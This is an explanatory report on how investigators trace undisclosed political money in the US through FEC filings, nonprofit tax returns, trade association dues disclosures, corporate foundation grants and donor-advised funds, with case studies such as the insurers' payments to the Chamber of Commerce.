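CREW's *Comments Regarding the Interim Rulemaking REG 2020‐05* (2022) argued that the Republican statement repeated the error the courts had just corrected. If (c)(1) covers only money for express advocacy, it covers the same donors as (c)(2)(C), and the appeals court had already rejected that reading. CREW also pointed out that the FEC had unanimously accepted in 2018 that the $3 million gift to support Mandel was reportable, although the donor had not restricted it to express advocacy.

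CREW has the better argument on the text of the law. The Republicans' concern about vagueness is much weaker for a donor who writes "help defeat Senator Smith" than for one who gives no instruction, whose motives a nonprofit may have to guess. In July 2022, however, Wiley noted that no court had ruled on the statement, and three commissioners were enough to block a case.

CREW also objected to the interim rule. The FEC had excused Crossroads partly because the commission's regulation did not mention the duty in (c)(1), and the new rule again left that duty out of the regulation's text. CREW asked the commission to at least copy the statute's wording into the regulation, so that no group could claim it lacked notice.

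Wiley expected many nonprofits to avoid the uncertainty by spending on electioneering communications and other activities instead of returning to independent expenditures. Crossroads had made no independent expenditures since 2014. The Form 5 dispute therefore affects only part of the hidden money. Legum (2026), in *$1.4 billion in dark money*, counted both nonprofits' own election spending and their gifts to super PACs in the 2026 midterms.

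### What the FEC can do without a quorum

All three commissioners who wrote the 2022 statement have since left the FEC, but the remaining members cannot replace it with a broader policy. The commission lost its four-member quorum when Dickerson's resignation took effect at the end of April 2025, and Trainor's departure that October left only two members, both Democrats.

The public can still follow D's money as far as C. In *Statement on One Year Without Quorum*, Broussard (2026), the commission's chair, wrote that staff were still reviewing campaign reports, publishing data, answering committees' questions and accepting complaints. The agency's lawyers still recommend whether to pursue those complaints. The FEC's inspector general wrote in *Management and Performance Challenges Facing the FEC for FY 2026* (2025) that staff could continue investigations the commissioners had already authorized.

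The FEC cannot authorize a new investigation, which is how it might get past C. It also cannot resolve enforcement cases, impose fines, adopt rules or issue advisory opinions. Raw Story's *'We are hobbled'* (2026) relayed the findings of an October 2026 CBS News examination of the results. The commission had not resolved any enforcement cases since May 2025. In the preceding 12 months, it had closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. Its backlog had grown from 154 cases to 307 in a year, and the stalled complaints included allegations against politicians of both parties.

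The shortage of Republicans also prevents the two Democrats from approving even routine business. An internal directive allows a commission with fewer than four members to handle 20 kinds of routine matters, such as approving contracts and issuing notices about committees that fail to file reports. But it treats a motion as rejected if all the votes for it come from one party. The agency also had 52 staff leave or due to leave between October 2024 and the end of 2025, including 13 from the general counsel's office and 13 from the compliance office.

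President Trump nominated two Republicans to the FEC in February 2026, and confirming both would restore the quorum if the two Democrats stayed. By early October, the Senate had not held a hearing on either nominee. A quorum would allow the FEC to investigate Alaska Headwaters, but the commissioners could still deadlock, as they first did over Crossroads when the FEC had all six members.

Delay can also end a case because the FEC has five years to act on a violation. NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* reported that some stalled investigations began in 2022 and 2023. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026) quotes a December 2 New York Times report that the commission will probably dismiss dozens of complaints. If it does, it may never use its power to demand the records that could identify the donors in those cases.

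## Reading the tax returns of social welfare groups

D's report to the FEC leads to C, so the next public record to check is C's tax return. That return, Form 990, is mainly a financial report, but it also lists who runs the group, whom it pays and which other organizations it supports. C must give a copy to anyone who asks, and free databases such as ProPublica's Nonprofit Explorer let readers search the returns of many groups at once. Groups that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can file a brief electronic notice instead of a return, but C received $600,000 from B alone, so it must file a return.

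### What C's return contains

| Part of the return | What an investigator can learn about C | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Total contributions | How much C raised in the year | Who gave it |
| Schedule B (donors) | The size of each large gift | Donors' names |
| Schedule C (politics and lobbying) | Total campaign spending, and the $500,000 paid to D | Most detail about lobbying, unless C collects dues |
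| Schedule I (grants) | Other organizations that received more than $5,000 | What they did with the money |
| Schedule R (related organizations) | Groups and companies that C controls, or that share its control | Allies with separate boards |
| Officers and contractors | Directors, officers and up to five contractors paid over $100,000 | Who chose the senator as a target |

Schedule B covers donors who gave $5,000 or more. The public copy omits their names but generally includes the amounts, unless an amount could identify the donor, according to the IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020). A single entry of $600,000 would show that C had one dominant funder, and the investigator could then look for that figure elsewhere.

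Schedule C provides a check on the FEC data because group C must list on it every political organization it paid. The campaign spending total on Schedule C may be larger than the total group C reported to the FEC, since the IRS counts some issue ads as campaign activity. A large gap suggests that group C bought ads it never had to report to the FEC.

Contractors can matter as much as officers. If C's best-paid contractor also bought D's television time, the two groups may have planned their work together, though a shared firm proves little by itself. Schedule R also lists companies that C owns outright, whose names may appear on ads or payments that do not mention C.

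### Matching grants across returns

C's return does not name B. But B is also tax-exempt, and it must list on its Schedule I each American organization to which it granted more than $5,000, along with the amount and the recipient's address and tax number. The investigator therefore searches other organizations' returns for grants to C. C's tax number is a better search term than its name, which grantmakers may abbreviate or misspell.

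The search finds B's grant of $600,000. If C's Schedule B lists an anonymous gift of the same size in the same period, the two are almost certainly the same payment. The figures can differ for innocent reasons, since B and C may use different tax years, or B may have paid in installments that fall on two of C's returns.

The match proves that B funded C. Whether B's money reached D depends on what else C had to spend. If C borrowed nothing, the minimum that must have come from B is C's gift to D, minus C's opening balance and its income from everyone except B. For example, if C started the year with nothing and raised $650,000, all but $50,000 of it from B, then at least $450,000 of its $500,000 gift to D must have come from B. If C instead raised $5 million that year, the result is below zero, and C could have paid D without using B's money.

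B's return may also show what the grant was for. Schedule I often lists the purpose as just "general support", but Schedule C must state how much B gave other organizations for campaign activity. A figure of $600,000 would suggest that B meant the grant for the election. If B entered zero, it told the IRS that the money was for something else.

The same subtraction works when a super PAC funds a nonprofit. Leading the Future reported giving $5 million to Build American AI, which must tell the IRS how much it raised in total, as NOTUS noted. Subtracting the $5 million from that total shows how much came from other sources, but doesn't identify them.

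### When the funder is a company or an individual

Matching works only if the funder files a public return that lists its grants, and companies and individuals do not file one. If A had given $600,000 directly to C, the public copy of C's return would show the amount but not A's name, and no other public return would supply it. A's $1 million in dues to B is just as hard to find, because B does not have to list what each member paid on its return.

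The technique therefore tends to identify intermediaries. An investigator who finds B can repeat the search for organizations that funded B, but the search usually ends at the first group funded by companies or individuals. Private foundations are an exception, since their public returns name their contributors as well as their grants. A charity that manages donor-advised funds also lists its grants, but it lists them as its own and doesn't name the donors who recommended them.

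### How late the returns arrive

Form 990 is due four and a half months after the organization's tax year ends, and an automatic extension adds six months. A grant made on the first day of the tax year may therefore stay out of public view for more than 22 months.

Suppose B paid C on August 3, 2026, three months before the midterms. If B uses the calendar year, its return is due on May 17, 2027, or on November 15, 2027, with the extension. The later date is 15 months after the grant and a year after the election. If B's tax year instead began on July 1, 2026, B could file as late as May 15, 2028, which is 21 months after the grant.

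The delay is longest for new groups, whose first tax year may begin shortly before an election. Political Wire noted a weeks-old nonprofit that had given at least $26 million to Democratic super PACs. If it formed in September, its first tax year could run through August 2027, and its first return might not be due until July 2028.

Political Wire's *Tax Filing Reveals Donors Behind Trump Library* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that the tax return of President Trump's library foundation was not released until November 2026 and did not name the donors who gave the foundation $57 million in 2025. A document that the foundation had given to the state of Florida helped identify them. A group's filings with state regulators are therefore worth checking, although the Supreme Court limited states' power to demand charities' donor lists in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021).

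### How donor names left the returns

For more than 50 years, groups like B and C had to identify their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B, as Inside Political Law's *Montana Federal Court Halts IRS Policy That Eliminated Reporting of Donor Information* (2019) explains. The IRS and the groups removed the names before releasing the returns to the public.

In July 2018 the IRS ended this requirement through Revenue Procedure 2018-38, a guidance document that it issued without asking for public comment. Montana's governor and revenue department sued, together with New Jersey. In *Bullock v. IRS*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana set the policy aside on July 30, 2019, because the IRS should have sought comments first. The court restored the requirement but left the IRS to decide whether it needed the names.

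The IRS proposed the same change as a regulation that September. It received 8,387 comments, held a hearing and issued the final rule on May 28, 2020. Social welfare groups and trade associations now report the amount of each large gift without the donor's name. Charities and political organizations must still report donors' names to the IRS.

The IRS argued that it rarely needed donors' names before it examined a group, and that collecting them risked accidental disclosure, which had happened before. Opponents replied that asking for names during an examination would warn the group and give it time to hide or destroy evidence. The IRS answered that the letter opening an examination already alerts the group. That is a fair response about warnings, but it does not help the agency spot a suspicious donor before deciding whom to examine. The IRS said it did not choose cases by looking for suspicious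 donors.

Opponents also feared that foreign money would become harder to detect. The IRS responded that Congress had not charged it with enforcing campaign finance laws, and that tax privacy law generally barred it from sharing the names with the agencies that do enforce them. Attorneys general from 19 states and the District of Columbia described how states used the data, while 11 others said they did not rely on it.

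The rule changed little for outside investigators, because the public copy of the return had never included donors' names. It did end the routine reporting of those names to the IRS, which had created a second record outside the group's control. C must still keep the names and produce them in an IRS examination, which may never happen.

### No return of the names in 2025 or 2026

Recent changes and proposals have mostly concerned charities. On April 23, 2026, the Treasury announced plans to revise Form 990 to show more about charities' government grants and contracts, and about fiscal sponsorships, in which an established charity takes in money for a project that lacks its own exemption. EY's *Treasury announces pending Form 990 revisions amid push for greater transparency* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify any new questions. Under a separate proposal, described in CBS News'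 *IRS proposal would force nonprofits to disclose fraud or terrorism convictions*, the IRS would ask about the records of a group's leaders. Neither change would restore donor names to the returns of B or C.

Opponents of donor reporting want the IRS to collect even less donor information. In July, *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's legal center had sued to end the collection of donor information from nonprofits. On November 25, the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit upheld the rule that charities must identify large donors to the IRS, according to *In Free Speech v. Dark Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors* (Beihl, 2026). The public still cannot see most of those donors' names.

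### How much politics a social welfare group may do

If politics became C's primary activity, C would be a political organization under section 527 of the tax code, the category that includes super PACs, and would have to disclose its donors. Disclosure is often a more important difference than tax. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted in *Freedom Path, Inc. v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025) that the tax bill might hardly change, because a 527 organization gets a similar benefit.

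The statute requires a 501(c)(4) group to operate "exclusively" for social welfare. Under a 1959 regulation, a group meets that test if it is "primarily engaged" in promoting social welfare, which does not include campaign activity. The IRS concluded in 1981 that such a group may do some campaign work as long as that is not its primary activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) gives the same limit for trade associations.

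No regulation sets a limit on how much a social welfare group may spend on politics. In 2015 John Koskinen, then head of the IRS, said that a group should spend less than 49 percent of its money on politics. C's $500,000 gift to D would fit within that figure only if C spent more than $1.02 million in total. B's $600,000 grant would not cover that, so C would need other money, and at least $520,000 of its spending would have to be nonpolitical.

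C might meet part of that requirement by making grants to other social welfare groups. If such grants count as nonpolitical, a chain of groups can put far more than half of a donor's money into elections. A first group that receives $1 million could spend $490,000 on politics and grant $510,000 to a second, which could spend $249,900 of that on politics. Together they would spend about 74 percent of the original gift on politics, while each spent only 49 percent of what it received.

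It is also unclear which ads count. The IRS weighs a list of factors, including whether an ad names a candidate, runs during a campaign, targets voters in a particular election and discusses the candidate's position. C's ad about Senator Smith and the electric bill would meet all four in October. But mentioning an upcoming Senate vote on electricity prices would weigh against counting it, and the IRS has not said how much weight each factor gets. C is the first to decide whether the ad counts, when it fills in Schedule C.

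The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 and never finished them. Since fiscal year 2016, Congress has barred the agency, as a condition of its funding, from issuing new general guidance on the standard. According to RSM, an accounting firm, the condition also prevents the IRS from applying any standard other than the one in place in 2010.

On September 30, 2025, the court in *Freedom Path* ruled that the IRS's existing test for 501(c)(4) status was unconstitutionally vague. The IRS had refused that status to Freedom Path, a group formed in 2011 that spent heavily on a Utah senator's reelection in 2012. The judge did not grant the exemption, because neither side had offered a replacement test that was both clear and grounded in the law. She also could not send the application back to the IRS, because the agency had no valid standard to apply and, as KPMG (2025) explained, Congress had barred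 it from writing a new one.

The proposed replacements differ widely. Freedom Path suggested a cap of 49 percent. The IRS argued that even a much smaller share can be too much, but would not give a number. Campaign Legal Center and CREW (2026) told the court that neither test follows the statute. They argue that "exclusively" should be read literally, and that groups that want to spend on elections can organize under section 527. At a hearing on May 12, 2026, the government asked the judge not to set a numerical or other bright-line test, according to Law360's *Freedom Path, Inc v. Internal Revenue Service et al*.

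Their reading fits the word "exclusively" best, but it would overturn an IRS position that is more than 40 years old and that Congress has left in place. Another court, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, has already moved partway toward their reading. It ruled against Memorial Hermann, a health care organization, under a test that lets the IRS deny exemption over a single significant activity outside a group's exempt purpose. Tuck, Dickerson and Reid (2025), in *Nonprofits Face Uncertainty Over Political Activity Rules*, say the test effectively holds 501(c)(4) groups to the same standard as charities.

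The IRS has seldom enforced even the looser test. ProPublica reported in 2019 that the agency had received thousands of complaints about these groups since 2015 and had revoked no exemptions for excessive political spending. A group that loses its exemption today could cite *Freedom Path* to argue that the IRS judged it by an unconstitutional standard.

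## Tracing company money through trade association dues

B's tax return does not show what A paid in dues, and A's return is confidential. If B publishes a membership list, an investigator can learn that A belongs to B, but not that A paid $1 million. The investigator can learn the amount only if A publishes it or someone who knows about the payment reveals it. A tax rule about dues creates a partial record that helps when A publishes something.

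### The nondeductible share and the proxy tax

A business can normally deduct its association dues as an expense. Section 162(e) of the Internal Revenue Code denies the deduction for money spent on influencing legislation, taking part in election campaigns, swaying the public on elections or legislation, or lobbying senior executive branch officials. Because members cannot know how the association spent their dues, section 6033(e) requires it to tell them what share is nondeductible. The IRS's *Nondeductible Lobbying and Political Expenditures* (2004) explains that the association must give this notice when it bills members or when they pay. If it doesn't, it owes a "proxy tax" on the spending at the highest corporate rate, now 21 percent.

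Suppose again that B collects $10 million in dues, including A's $1 million, and spends $4 million of it on lobbying and politics. B tells its members that 40 percent of their dues are nondeductible. A can then deduct only $600,000 of its dues, and losing the deduction for the other $400,000 costs it $84,000 in tax.

| Record | What it shows | Can the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| B's notice to A | 40 percent is nondeductible | No |
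| A's tax return | A's deductions | No |
| Schedule C of B's return | $10 million in dues, $4 million nondeductible | Yes |
| A's report on its political spending | $400,000 to B | Only if A chooses to publish it |

An investigator who has the last two records can divide A's $400,000 by 40 percent to get the full $1 million. B's return alone shows how much of B's spending is political, but not who paid for it.

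Even the $400,000 is little help in tracing the advertisement, because it is A's share of everything B spent on lobbying and politics. If B counted its grant to C as political, A's proportional share of that grant was $60,000, and the other $340,000 went to work that B's lobbying reports may partly describe. The notice contains no such detail. For example, the sample notice for local associations in the National Association of Realtors' *Local Associations Now Liable for Proxy Tax* gives members a single figure, 15 percent.

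Some of the spending can also be reported a year late. If B estimates $4 million but spends $5 million in an election year, it can ask the IRS to waive the proxy tax on the extra $1 million and add that amount to the next year's notice. A's report for the election year would then understate its share of B's spending.

B can also pay the proxy tax and send no notice, as the Congressional Research Service's *Deductibility of Corporate Campaign Expenditures* notes. B would owe $840,000 on its $4 million, and A could deduct all its dues. A would then have no nondeductible figure from B to publish.

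Trade associations objected to these rules from the start. The law firm Arnold & Porter (1994) reported that they were bringing a constitutional challenge and complaining that the tax applied at the top corporate rate regardless of an association's income. However, an association can avoid the tax by sending the notice. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the challenge in 1999.

### How the insurers' $86.2 million came to light

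In 2009, health insurers were negotiating with Democrats in Congress over President Obama's health care bill while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's leading business lobby, ran advertisements against it. That August, the insurers' trade association, America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), gave the Chamber $86.2 million, but the public did not learn the amount for 15 months.

Some details emerged in January 2010, when KFF Health News' *Major Insurers Funded Chamber Of Commerce Ads Attacking Health Bills* summarized a National Journal report based on two lobbyists' accounts. Six insurers (Aetna, Cigna, Humana, Kaiser Foundation Health Plans, UnitedHealth Group and WellPoint) had reportedly given between $10 million and $20 million for the Chamber's advertising. AHIP had solicited the money and passed it on. AHIP said the insurers had "readily agreed" to contribute when employers,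 who were their customers, asked them to.

The Chamber and AHIP both released their 2009 tax returns on November 16, 2010, two weeks after the midterm elections and eight months after the health care bill became law. The Chamber's return showed $86.2 million from a single unnamed group. AHIP's return showed almost $87 million to unnamed advocacy organizations for outreach, advertising and coalition building on health care. The amounts were close, but neither return named the other party. A person briefed on the payment told Bloomberg News that AHIP was the Chamber's donor, and *Insurers Gave U.S. Chamber $86 Million Used to Oppose Obama's Health Law* (Armstrong, 2010) reported the link on November 17.

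Schedule I, the list of grants, must name the recipients, so AHIP probably reported its payment to the Chamber as something other than a grant. An investigator searching other groups' Schedule I filings for the Chamber would not have found the payment.

The payment was easier to match because it was so large. It was larger than AHIP's entire budget the year before and, according to Talking Points Memo's *Chamber's Anti-Health Care Advocacy Financed By Insurers, Big Dollar Contributions*, made up 42 percent of the contributions the Chamber received in 2009. The Chamber received 15 other contributions of $1 million or more and 229 between $100,000 and $250,000, so a payment like A's would have been much harder to pick out.

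The pattern repeated in 2010, when AHIP listed $16.5 million in payments to unnamed groups and the Chamber listed about $16.2 million from one source. National Journal's *AHIP Gave More Than $100 Million to Chamber's Efforts*, published in June 2012, identified that source as AHIP, which brought the two-year total to $102.4 million. Its reporter, Chris Frates, later compared AHIP's return with that of the National Federation of Independent Business, a small business lobby, and found that AHIP had paid the federation $850,000 in 2011. A Center for Public Integrity column noted that this equaled 4,722 of the federation's $180 memberships.

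None of these filings showed which insurers had supplied AHIP's money. Even if the six companies named in January 2010 had given the full $20 million, more than $66 million of the 2009 payment could not be traced to a named company. Insurers either declined to comment to Armstrong or did not respond. The public therefore learned that AHIP had made the payment and roughly what it was for, but not how much each insurer had contributed.

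Trevor Potter, a former FEC chairman, told Bloomberg that the arrangement let insurers "have it both ways" by staying in the negotiations while the Chamber attacked the bill. AHIP said it had supported groups that shared its views, as other major stakeholders had. Its statement answers the charge that the spending was improper, but not the complaint that lawmakers and viewers could not consider where the money came from while the bill was pending.

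### What large companies publish about their dues

Much more of this money would be visible if companies reported it themselves, and many now do. The main measure of this reporting is the *2025 CPA-Zicklin Index of Corporate Political Disclosure and Accountability* (2025), produced by the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that campaigns for disclosure, with a research center at the Wharton School. Analysts scored 494 S&P 500 companies on 24 indicators, using only what each company had posted on its website. Companies get full points for a "yes", half for a "partial" and none for a "no". Reporting payments to trade associations is worth up to six points, while reporting what those associations then paid to others is worth only two.

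The average score was 60.4 percent, up from 39.8 percent in 2015. Of the companies scored, 34.0 percent fully disclosed their payments to trade associations, 18.2 percent disclosed some information and 12.3 percent told associations not to use the companies' money for elections. The remaining 35.4 percent did none of these. Disclosure is far rarer among somewhat smaller companies. In a separate group of 489 companies in the Russell 1000 but not the S&P 500, 85.7 percent disclosed nothing about their association payments.

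Even a company with a high score may disclose too little for an outsider to trace its money. Most companies that report association payments give only the nondeductible portion, and many leave out associations that they pay less than a threshold, such as $25,000 a year. Visa, which scored 100 percent, promises to name the associations that receive at least $25,000 from it and to publish the "aggregate amount" of their lobbying expenditures. A single total for several associations doesn't show how much each one received. Visa also says it will report political contributions made with its dues if it is told of them, so this disclosure depends on what the associations tell it.

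Four companies (Clorox, FirstEnergy, Nucor and Sempra) have endorsed a stricter code that calls on them to find out and publish where their contributions end up. A company that followed it fully would have to ask its trade association about a grant to another group, and then ask what that group did with the money.

The Center for Political Accountability's *Maintaining an Ethical Compass in Turbulent Times* (2026) added up companies' disclosures for 2015 to 2022 and found about $1.39 billion in payments to trade associations. That was more than half of the political spending the companies reported, and more than eight times what they reported giving to 501(c)(4) groups. The true total must be higher, since many companies report nothing.

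### Objections from companies and associations

After the AHIP payment became public, the Chamber said it supported its members' privacy "just as every American wants their privacy protected". Members can face boycotts or political retaliation over an association's positions, and the center's own report describes presidential attacks on companies and a White House rating of their loyalty. The Supreme Court's exception for donors who face threats or reprisals covers only the most serious cases. The privacy argument is weaker for a public company because it is spending its shareholders' money.

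Companies also point out that they join associations for many reasons and may disagree with some of the associations' positions. If A joined B for its technical standards, a headline saying that A paid to defeat the senator would be unfair. A can reduce the risk of such a headline by publishing its reasons for joining, or by telling B not to spend A's dues on elections. That instruction formally separates A from the campaign, but it may not change what B spends, because B can use A's dues for rent and other members' dues for politics.

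Reporting also takes staff time, though thresholds limit how much. A already needs the most basic figure, the nondeductible share, for its taxes.

### Shareholder proposals and the SEC

Many companies began disclosing after their shareholders asked. Under Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), shareholders who own enough stock can put a proposal to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Proposals on political spending are usually requests, so a company may ignore even a majority vote.

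*2026 Proxy Season* (Carroll, Pahlic and Freed, 2026) reports that the center's allies filed its model proposal at 29 companies that season, and that ten agreed to adopt some or all of it. The 12 proposals that reached a vote won average support of 31.7 percent, down from 41 percent in 2025. EconoTimes' *Political Spending Disclosure Proposals Draw 42% Support in Broadridge Data* (2026) gives an average of 42 percent, based on data from Broadridge, which handles shareholder voting. The two averages may cover different proposals or weight the votes differently.

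Companies that reached agreements with shareholders averaged 79.0 percent on the 2025 Index, compared with 65.1 percent for those that received a proposal but made no agreement and 47.1 percent for those that had never received one. The center says the link holds after accounting for company size. But it is hard to know how much of the difference the proposals caused, because companies already willing to disclose are more likely to sign an agreement. Five S&P 500 companies had published none of their 2024 political spending despite past agreements.

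The SEC has been withdrawing from companies' decisions to exclude shareholder proposals. Companies that wanted to leave out a proposal used to ask SEC staff for a "no-action" letter, which said the staff would not recommend enforcement if they did. These letters were not binding but played a key role in deciding which proposals reached a vote (Congressional Research Service, 2026). In November 2025, the staff stopped reviewing most requests. A company could still get a letter of "no objection", but the staff based it solely on the company's own statement that it had grounds for exclusion (Mondaq, *SEC to Defer to Companies Excluding Most Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposals*). In August 2026, the staff stopped answering requests altogether (Deloitte, *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8*, 2026).

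The first of these changes had less effect on political spending proposals than its supporters may have hoped. Only six of the 29 companies excluded the center's proposal on their own authority in 2026. A shareholder sued one of the six, which settled by agreeing to adopt part of the proposal.

On September 16, 2026, the SEC proposed a much larger change, which would rescind Rule 14a-8 entirely. Under its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), state law and each company's governing documents would determine whether shareholders could make such proposals. A shareholder might still raise one at the meeting, but management would have more freedom to vote other shareholders' proxies against it unless those shareholders opted out.

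Ballotpedia News quotes a representative of SEC Chairman Paul Atkins as saying the rule may exceed the agency's authority and intrude on state law. Critics of shareholder proposals also complain that many of them promote special interests with little connection to the company's value. John Coates, a Harvard law professor and former SEC official, argues in the foreword to the Index that political spending is a financial risk and that investors react when they learn of it. His argument applies better to large payments than to routine dues. Recent votes don't clearly support either side, since political spending proposals fell well short of a majority on average but drew more support than most shareholder requests on social issues.

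The SEC could in principle require every public company to report its dues, as a group of law professors asked in 2011. Congress has blocked this since December 2015 through a rider, a condition attached to the agency's funding. The rider bars the SEC from finalizing, issuing or implementing a rule on the disclosure of political contributions, gifts to tax-exempt organizations or trade association dues. Companies can still disclose voluntarily, which is why shareholder pressure matters so much.

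### Whether disclosure changes the spending

A company that starts publishing its dues might spend less on politics, or it might move the money somewhere less visible. For example, it could pay its trade association less and give the difference directly to a 501(c)(4) group. According to the Index, half of S&P 500 companies neither disclose nor restrict their payments to 501(c)(4) groups, compared with about 35 percent for trade associations.

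Coates doubts that companies just reroute their political money. He says political activities are generally complements, so a company with a political action committee is more likely to employ lobbyists and to fund politically active trade groups. But this comparison between companies does not show what a single company does after it adopts a disclosure policy, and a company with a lot at stake in Washington may simply do more of every political activity.

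The Index cannot answer the question because it scores what companies publish, not how much they spend. A better test would follow the same companies' payments through every channel before and after they began to disclose. Researchers would need records of the payments that companies do not report, since any diverted money would be among them.

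## Charitable gifts and donor-advised funds as political channels

A company that wants political influence can also give money to charity. Charities exempt under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates, but they may comment on proposed regulations and do a limited amount of lobbying. Members of Congress like to take credit for the charities in their districts. A company can deduct a charitable gift, but not the share of its trade association dues that pays for lobbying.

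A company does not have to name the charities it gives to directly, but if it gives through its own foundation, the foundation must list its grants on a public tax return. Research on corporate giving therefore relies on data about foundation grants, which made up about $5.5 billion of the $17.8 billion that American corporations gave in 2014.

### Grants that follow committee seats

In 2010, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to the Joe Baca Foundation, a charity in the California district of Representative Joe Baca. Baca sat on the House Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was lobbying over credit card fees. One small grant proves little, but *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) looked for a pattern in the giving of 324 foundations tied to Fortune 500 and S&P 500 companies from 1998 to 2014.

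For each company and House member, the researchers counted how many of the company's top lobbying issues fell under the member's committees. Simply comparing districts could show a correlation between charitable giving and committee seats even if a company had no political motive. For example, Bank of America has many employees in New York and may give to charities there for that reason, while New York's representatives often seek seats on the Financial Services Committee.

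The study therefore followed the same foundation's grants to the same district over time, as the representative joined or left committees. It also controlled for changes that affected all giving to a district, or all giving by a foundation, in a given Congress. The timing of committee changes is useful because seats often open when senior members leave, and neither the company nor the district can easily predict those departures.

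When a member of Congress's committees covered 1 percent more issues relevant to a company, the company's PAC contributions to the member rose by about 0.64 percent and its foundation's grants to the member's district rose by about 0.04 percent. Both kinds of giving fell when a representative left Congress, then recovered as the successor gained seniority. After allowing for size, sector and state, a charity was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate foundation grant if a member of Congress sat on its board.

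To estimate how much of the giving was political, Bertrand and colleagues made three assumptions:

- PAC contributions are entirely political.
- Nonpolitical gifts do not respond to committee seats.
- A relevant committee seat makes political charity and PAC contributions more valuable to the company in equal proportion.

If all charitable giving were political, it should respond as strongly as PAC giving did. Its response was 6.3 percent as strong (0.040 divided by 0.637), so an estimated 6.3 percent of the giving was political, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 percent.

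This share of the roughly $18 billion that corporations gave in 2014 is $1.13 billion. That is about 2.5 times annual PAC contributions to candidates ($464 million) and 35 percent of federal lobbying spending ($3.2 billion).

The dollar figure is much less certain than the pattern behind it, because it extends a result about foundations to direct corporate gifts, which the study could not observe. The same share of only the $5.5 billion that passed through foundations is about $350 million, which is less than PAC giving. Direct gifts could be more political than foundation grants because they are harder to trace, but nobody has measured this. The figure also depends on the third assumption. If a committee seat raised the value of PAC money twice as much as that of charity, the political share would double to 12.6 percent.

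The study gives good evidence that, on average, companies' charitable giving responds to political incentives. It cannot identify which grants were political or show that any legislator did anything in return. Some of the response may also be less calculated. For example, a representative who joins a relevant committee will probably meet the company's staff more often and may mention local charities to them.

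### Grants followed by comments to regulators

Charities can also help a company by appearing to agree with it independently. Federal agencies must generally publish proposed rules and consider public comments before making them final. A regulator may discount a bank's comments on mortgage rules but give more weight to a housing charity that makes the same argument, especially if the regulator does not know that the bank funds the charity.

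*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched corporate foundation grants to comments that organizations filed with federal agencies from 2003 to 2016. The sample included 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits. In the year of a grant or the year after, the company and the nonprofit were 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule than that pair's usual pattern would predict. The increase was 46 percent after allowing for yearly changes in each organization's overall activity. Under these stricter controls, grants made after the comments showed no link, which makes it less likely that shared interests alone explain the result.

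The researchers then measured whether the comments resembled each other, using a method called latent semantic analysis:

1. They combined everything an organization had submitted on a rule in a given year into one document.
2. They counted its words, giving more weight to words that appear in few other documents.
3. They used patterns in which words occur together to turn each document into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space.
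4. They compared the directions of the company's and the nonprofit's documents. The smaller the angle between them, the more similar the comments.

After a recent grant, a donor's and grantee's comments were more similar than usual by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation, a small change that is not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Because similar words can express opposite views, the study also compared how negative the comments were. It found no sign that grantees opposed their donors, but the grantees' tone did not move closer to the donors' either. The evidence that grants lead nonprofits to comment is therefore much stronger than the evidence that grants change what they write.

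Agencies also seemed to pay more attention to a company when a recent grantee had commented on the same rule. The agency's published discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment, by about 16 percent of a standard deviation. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, the discussion cited the company about 33 percent more often. Accounting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results. The study compared comments with the agency's explanation of the rule, because the legal text is written too differently to compare, so it does not show how often the rule itself changed in the company's favor.

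Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. A company may pay nonprofits to say what it wants, or it may find nonprofits that already agree with it and fund them so they can speak. Data on grants and comments cannot fully distinguish between these explanations. Even in the second case, a regulator who does not know about the funding may overestimate how much independent support the company has.

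Internal records and admissions are better evidence of intent. The researchers cite a New York Times report that the Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organization, had received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. In 2014, the conference filed comments with state regulators that copied the utility's lobbying materials word for word. The regulators cited those comments when they cut the state's energy efficiency goals by 90 percent. The conference's director later acknowledged that the money depended on supporting the utilities. A leaked 1994 budget from the Mobil Foundation was more explicit, with a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil" for most of its grants. In one, the foundation wrote that a grantee could challenge the Environmental Protection Agency "behind-the-scenes".

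An investigator can repeat part of this work by comparing a company foundation's list of grants with the comments on regulations.gov, the federal website for rulemaking. A match shows that a nonprofit received a grant from the foundation and commented on the same rule as the company, but not that the grant paid for the comment.

### How a donor-advised fund replaces the donor's name

Corporate foundations put their own names on their grants. A donor-advised fund, by contrast, is an account at a charity called the sponsor. The sponsor makes grants in its own name on the account holder's recommendation. DonorsTrust, which serves conservative and libertarian donors, is one of the best-known sponsors in politics, and the Tides Foundation similarly serves progressive donors. Most sponsors have no particular politics, and several of the largest grew out of investment firms such as Fidelity and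 Vanguard.

Suppose the owner of company A wants to give $600,000 to E, a small charity that campaigns against electricity regulation.

1. The owner gives $600,000 to DonorsTrust and can claim the tax deduction at once. DonorsTrust now legally controls the money.
2. The owner recommends a grant to E. DonorsTrust may refuse, but sponsors almost always follow such recommendations.
3. DonorsTrust sends $600,000 to E. It can give E the owner's name or withhold it, as the owner prefers.
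4. DonorsTrust lists the grant to E on its public tax return, along with its grants from all its other accounts. The return does not say which account paid for which grant.

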